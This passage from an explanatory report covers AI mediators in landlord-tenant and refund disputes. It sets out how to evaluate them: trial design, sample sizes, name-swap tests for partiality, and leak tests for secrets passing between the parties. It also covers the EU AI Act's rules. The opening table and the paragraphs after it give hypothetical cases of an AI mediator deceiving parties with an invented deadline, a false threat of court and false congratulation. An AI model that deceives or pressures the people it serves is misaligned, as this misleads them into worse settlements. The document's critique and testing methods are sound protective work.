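| "He remembers the carpet differently." (He had called her a liar.) | Tenant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "A hearing could take months, and either of you could lose." | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "With 600, you could pay Friday's rent." | Tenant | Yes | No | Yes |
| "He'll go to court before he pays more than 600." | Tenant | No | No | No |
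| "This proposal expires at five o'clock." | Both | No | Yes | No |
| "Click to accept, or write 200 words explaining your refusal." | Both | Yes | Yes | No |
| "This is a better deal than I expected you to get." | Each, privately | No | Yes | Yes |

The message about rent resembles a case that Coben and Love approve of. The mediator Margaret Shaw learned that a plaintiff was struggling with his mortgage, and later pointed out that the money on offer would pay it off. This helped him see what the offer was worth to him. The AI mediator's remark is just as true, but the AI has made no matching argument to the landlord. It could fix this, without mentioning the rent, by telling the landlord that a slightly higher offer might end the dispute before his next tenant arrives.

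The claim about going to court fails every test. It could cost the tenant up to 100, and it makes refusing look more dangerous than it is. If the mediator told the landlord a matching lie about her, both parties would be treated equally, but the lies would still be unacceptable. The invented deadline is unacceptable too, even though it deceives both parties equally.

The demand for a written explanation is made openly and applies to both parties, but it makes refusing more work than accepting. The last message pressures no one, yet it is true only for the landlord, who is paying less than the mediator expected. Coben and Love object to this kind of false congratulation and suggest praising the parties' hard work instead.

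Checking messages one at a time can miss a pattern. The charity facilitators that shifted one allocation by 5.5 percentage points often only repeated members' own proposals, and any one of those messages might have passed review. Because the number of claims seems to drive persuasion, an operator should also count the arguments each side receives. Limiting the mediator to short messages might reduce its advantage over people, but it could also deprive the parties of useful facts.

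### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

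The ban applies if distorting people's behaviour is either the aim of the system or its effect, so a developer can't escape it just by showing that the distortion wasn't the goal. But the ban refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which leaves room for argument about systems that learned them in training. A separate part of the article bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. That could matter if a mediator used the tenant's need for rent money against her.

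The harm threshold probably excludes most small disputes. The invented deadline is deceptive and may well change the tenant's decision, but losing 100 of a deposit is unlikely to count as significant harm. The ban is more likely to apply if an AI mediator deceives a worker into giving up a year's unpaid wages, or a parent into giving up contact with a child.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August of that year, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a retailer's refund chatbot, older consumer law may be more useful. EU rules forbid traders to rush consumers into a decision by falsely claiming that terms are available only for a very short time, and they don't require proof of significant harm. It is less certain whether those rules cover offers to settle a refund claim as well as offers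 to sell something.

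## Testing an AI mediator before relying on it

A court or company considering an AI mediator needs to know whether people end up better off with it than without it. This requires a trial on comparable disputes, plus separate tests for hidden partiality and leaks, which the trial can miss.

### What to measure

The dispute over the basketball jersey shows how one measure can mislead. The table below uses Hale and Gratch's points system to score three outcomes for the buyer and the average seller.

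| Outcome | Buyer | Average seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 14 | 54.6 | 68.6 |
| Partial refund, both reviews removed, both apologise | 57.5 | 64.9 | 122.4 |
| Full refund, both reviews removed, both apologise | 86 | 45.4 | 131.4 |

A settlement rate counts the two deals equally. The full refund has the higher total, but it leaves the seller worse off than if nothing had changed. Hale and Gratch's scoring doesn't show this loss because it gives both sides zero if anyone walks away, so any deal on these terms looks better than none. It also means that a higher average total may reflect only more agreements rather than better ones. A trial should compare each party's result with what that party would have had without a deal.

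| Outcome | Usable measure | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of all disputes that end in a signed agreement | Talks that lead nowhere |
| Joint gains | What both parties gain over having no deal, as a share of the most they could have gained | Deals that miss a good trade |
| Split | Each party's share of those gains | Deals that regularly favour one side |
| Accuracy | Share of correct decisions in test cases with a known answer | Quick agreement on the wrong answer |
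| Participation | Each person's share of the messages, and whose facts and ideas reach the final text | A group that ignores its quiet members |
| Satisfaction | Separate ratings of the terms, the fairness of the process, the relationship and one's own performance | People who feel pressured or unheard |
| Compliance | Share of all disputes that end in an agreement the parties are still keeping six months later | Agreements that soon collapse |

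Testers can easily calculate the split when they know both parties' limits. If a tenant would accept as little as 550 of her deposit and the landlord would pay up to 700, a settlement of 600 gives her 50 of the 150 between their limits, or a third.

Accuracy is harder to measure in a real refund dispute, because often nobody knows who is right. Testers can write cases in which they set the facts. They can also compare a mediator's forecasts with judges' decisions in cases that don't settle, although those cases may be unusual.

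Satisfaction needs to be measured separately because people can prefer a facilitator that improves nothing else, as the charity groups did. Parisi and colleagues recommend measuring how much each person speaks, how much they influence the result, and how included they feel.

If a mediator has no effect and researchers test seven outcomes separately at the 5% level, they have up to a 30% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. They should therefore name their main outcome before the trial starts.

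### Running the trial

A computer should assign each dispute at random to the AI, a trained human mediator or no mediator, which removes the selection effect. Everything else should be the same for all three groups. Hale and Gratch's sellers had to wait for a human mediator to become available, so the researchers also made sellers wait about five minutes for the AI, which could have started at once. Without that delay, the sellers who got the AI might have been less irritated than those who got a human.

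Researchers should then count every dispute in the group to which the computer assigned it, even if the parties refuse to take part. Suppose that 50 of the 100 disputes assigned to the AI would settle with or without it, and that the parties to 20 of the other 50 refuse to use it. If the researchers drop those 20, the settlement rate becomes 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, and the AI appears to have raised the rate by 12.5 percentage points even though it had no effect.

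The group with no mediator is necessary because people settle many disputes by themselves, as they did almost half the time in the jersey experiment. If the test were run in a court, people in this group would go to their hearing as usual and could still settle beforehand.

Trained mediators are the most expensive part of the design. Parisi and colleagues left out human facilitators because they cost too much, few organisations would hire one for a five-minute meeting, and facilitators differ from one another. That reasoning suits short meetings, where the realistic alternative to AI is no facilitator, but a court that already has a mediation programme needs to know what it would lose by replacing its mediators. Bergen and Kraus compared AI with professionals, but only in preparing one party for a mediation.

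The parties in a test also need something at stake. Hale and Gratch's sellers could earn up to $3 on top of a $3.50 fee, much less than most people stand to gain or lose in a real dispute. The study's human mediators earned a bonus only if the parties agreed, which gave them the same incentive to get a deal as an AI trained to maximise settlements. Paying mediators a fixed fee would avoid this.

A laboratory experiment is better for measuring joint gains and how they are split, because researchers know the parties' limits, while a trial in a court or on a marketplace is better for measuring satisfaction and compliance. A court with too few mediators for its caseload could assign them by lottery, creating a randomised trial without denying anyone a service that was otherwise available.

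Follow-up should continue for months, since some agreements fail later. The Maryland researchers reached fewer than half of the participants by phone, and people who are easy to reach may be more content than the rest. Court records don't depend on participants responding. The compliance measure counts all disputes, not only those that ended in signed agreements, so a mediator can't score better by settling only the easy ones.

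### How many disputes a trial needs

In the jersey experiment, 58.0% of disputes with a novice human mediator ended in impasse, compared with 47.3% of those with the AI. A trial that could reliably detect a difference of that size would need this many disputes in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.580 × 0.420 + 0.473 × 0.527) / (0.580 − 0.473)² ≈ 340

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The middle part measures how much outcomes vary by chance. The last part is the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of disputes needed.

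| Question | Impasse rates compared | Disputes needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI do better than novice humans? | 58.0% and 47.3% | About 340 |
| Does the AI do better than no mediator? | 54.2% and 47.3% | About 820 |
| What could 50 disputes per group detect? | 58% and 31% | About 50 |

With 50 to 59 disputes per group, the jersey experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a real fall from 58.0% to 47.3%.

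A buyer may only need to know that a cheap AI is not much worse than a trained mediator. A trial that finds no significant difference doesn't establish this, because a small trial will usually find none even if the AI is somewhat worse. The buyer should decide beforehand how much lower the AI's settlement rate could acceptably be. If the AI and the trained mediators both settle half their disputes, a trial needs about 390 disputes per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of 10 percentage points.

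Differences between mediators increase these numbers. Suppose 20 mediators handle 17 disputes each, and 5% of the variation in outcomes comes from who the mediator is. Their 340 disputes provide only as much information as about 190 independent ones, so the group would need about 610 disputes to provide as much as 340 independent ones. Even 340 sessions of 53 minutes, the average in Maryland, add up to 300 hours of mediation.

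Researchers also have to allow for dropouts. Parisi and colleagues calculated that they needed 86 groups for their first experiment and 264 for their second. They recruited about that many, but only 68 and 225 groups finished, because a whole group's data became unusable when one member dropped out. They could manage with so few groups because each one tried every condition and could be compared with itself. Dispute trials can rarely use this design, because two people can't settle the same dispute twice.

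### Tests for partiality, steering and leaks

An AI mediator can be tested in some ways that a human mediator can't, because a human would remember the case. To check for partiality, a tester can swap the parties' names and rerun the case. Suppose the mediator proposes, on average, that a landlord called Omar return 640 of the deposit to a tenant called Emma. If the average falls to 610 when the names are swapped, the names account for the difference, because nothing else has changed.

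A language model's proposals vary from run to run, so the tester has to run each version repeatedly. If the proposals have a standard deviation of 40, 50 runs of each version are enough to detect a gap of 30 between their averages, but detecting a gap of 10 would take about 250. The parties' replies also change once the mediator says something different. The tester can avoid this by giving the mediator a fixed transcript and comparing only its next proposal.

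Swapping the roles requires more care, because landlords and tenants have different legal rights, so a fair mediator may treat them differently. A better test case is a dispute that looks the same from both sides, such as one between two flatmates who each say the other broke a shared television. If the mediator favours whoever speaks first, or whoever pays for the service, it is biased.

Parisi and colleagues' comparison of charity allocations with and without a facilitator is a good published example of a test for steering. Their first experiment tried models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as facilitators. Groups with Google's Gemini gave more to an animal-welfare charity than groups without a facilitator. But every round of that experiment had a facilitator, so the groups without one came from the second experiment and may have differed in other ways.

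Testing different models can help identify why a decision shifts. If several models shift it in the same direction, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as their instructions. If only one does, the cause is probably that model.

A tester can look for leaks by giving one party a distinctive fact, like the random identifiers described earlier, and searching for it in the mediator's messages to the other party. This search misses hints. A more sensitive test uses two versions of a case that differ only in the secret, such as whether the tenant urgently needs the money. Someone who sees only the mediator's messages to the landlord then guesses which version each came from. Without a leak, about half the guesses should be right, so 120 correct guesses out of 200 would be strong evidence of one.

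The tenant's lowest acceptable price is a less suitable secret for this test. If a mediator proposes the midpoint between the two parties' limits, its proposal changes when her limit changes, which reveals something about her limit. The tester would have to check whether the rest of the conversation reveals more than the proposal does.

| Test | Problem it can reveal | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Swap names and roles | Partiality | A proposal; the main experiments with AI mediators did not include it |
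| Compare final terms with and without the mediator | Steering | Used on charity groups |
| Change the model | Steering by one model | Used on charity groups and in simulated negotiations |
| Search for one party's secrets in messages to the other | Open leaks | Used on negotiating agents and assistants; a proposal for mediators |
| Guess the secret from the other party's messages | Hints | A proposal |

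### What institutions let AI do in 2026

The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of both arbitration and mediation, gives AI a much bigger role in arbitration. Its AI arbitrator handles construction disputes argued entirely in writing, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). If both parties agree to use the system, it analyses the case and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews, finalises and issues the award, as Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026) explains.

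For mediation, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a tool in May that drafts the parties' agreement to mediate, so its work ends before the talks begin. One likely reason for the difference from arbitration is that a person can check a draft award before it affects anyone, whereas a mediator's message can influence a party as soon as they read it. Having a human approve every message would remove much of the saving.

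In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced another tool that could affect settlement talks indirectly. It is a simulator that lets one party to a construction dispute see how an arbitrator might decide the case, based on that party's own submissions. If each side uses it separately, both may get forecasts that favour them, which would shrink the bargaining zone just as flattery from a mediator can.

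*AI Mediation*, an article from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, reports that most AI tools for mediation assist trained mediators rather than replace them. The Californian platform that offers an AI avatar as mediator is an exception. The article also describes an unusual use of ChatGPT by the mediator Myer Sankary. A landlord wanted $550,000 over a broken lease, and the lease's guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. Sankary asked ChatGPT for a figure, kept it secret, and got both sides to agree to accept it if they remained stuck. They resumed talks and settled at $270,000, close to ChatGPT's figure of $275,000.

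Sankary remained the mediator, but ChatGPT would have acted as an arbitrator if the talks had failed. Not knowing what number ChatGPT would choose may have pushed the parties to settle, though a single case can't show whether they would have settled anyway.

Court-run AI mediation is still a proposal in Canadian family law. *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (2026), an opinion article in CBA National Magazine, argues that almost everything needed for it already exists except the will to go ahead.

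Human reviewers can catch an invented fact or an unlawful term in a single case, but they can miss a slight slant that runs through every case. Institutions that require human review therefore still need the tests for partiality and steering.

### How the EU AI Act classifies AI mediators

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. AI used by courts is high-risk if it helps judges interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. *Recital 61* extends this to AI used by bodies that resolve disputes out of court, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

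Mediation mostly falls outside that class. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system is not high-risk under this rule if the procedure ends in a voluntary agreement or a recommendation that the parties can ignore. But EU law also lets parties ask a court to make a mediated agreement enforceable, which gives it the same effect as a judgment. Under the draft, whether an outcome has legal effects depends on national law and is assessed case by case. An outcome that binds only one party, such as the trader, is enough to count as having legal effects.

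| System | Probable class under the draft |
|---|---|
| A retailer's own refund chatbot | Not high-risk, because the retailer is not an impartial dispute-resolution body |
| A mediation centre's AI that suggests terms | Not high-risk if the agreement stays voluntary |
| The same AI, when a court makes the agreement enforceable | Unclear |
| A complaints board's AI that assesses claims, when the decision binds the trader | High-risk |
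| An AI that drafts arbitration awards | Probably high-risk, though Aceris Law considers the question unsettled |

The first row is an inference from the draft's definition of dispute resolution, which requires an impartial body. If the inference is right, these duties would not apply to the mediators with the most obvious reason to favour one side.

In July 2026, sixteen arbitration institutions objected to another part of the draft. They told the Commission that it risked regulating the wrong organisation, because they only administer cases, while independent arbitrators decide them.

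The high-risk duties for such systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They had been due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026.

A separate EU directive on consumer disputes, which member states must write into their own laws, covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. Dispute-resolution bodies must tell the parties when they use automated means, and the parties can ask for a person to review the outcome. The European Commission describes these safeguards as covering decisions about whether to take a case and how it ends. It is less clear whether they cover a suggestion from a mediator, which the customer is free to refuse.

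Most AI mediators will probably not be high-risk, so these rules may not require their developers to keep the records that outside testers need. A court or company can require in its contract those records, access to the system for name swaps and leak tests, and new testing whenever the developer changes the model.
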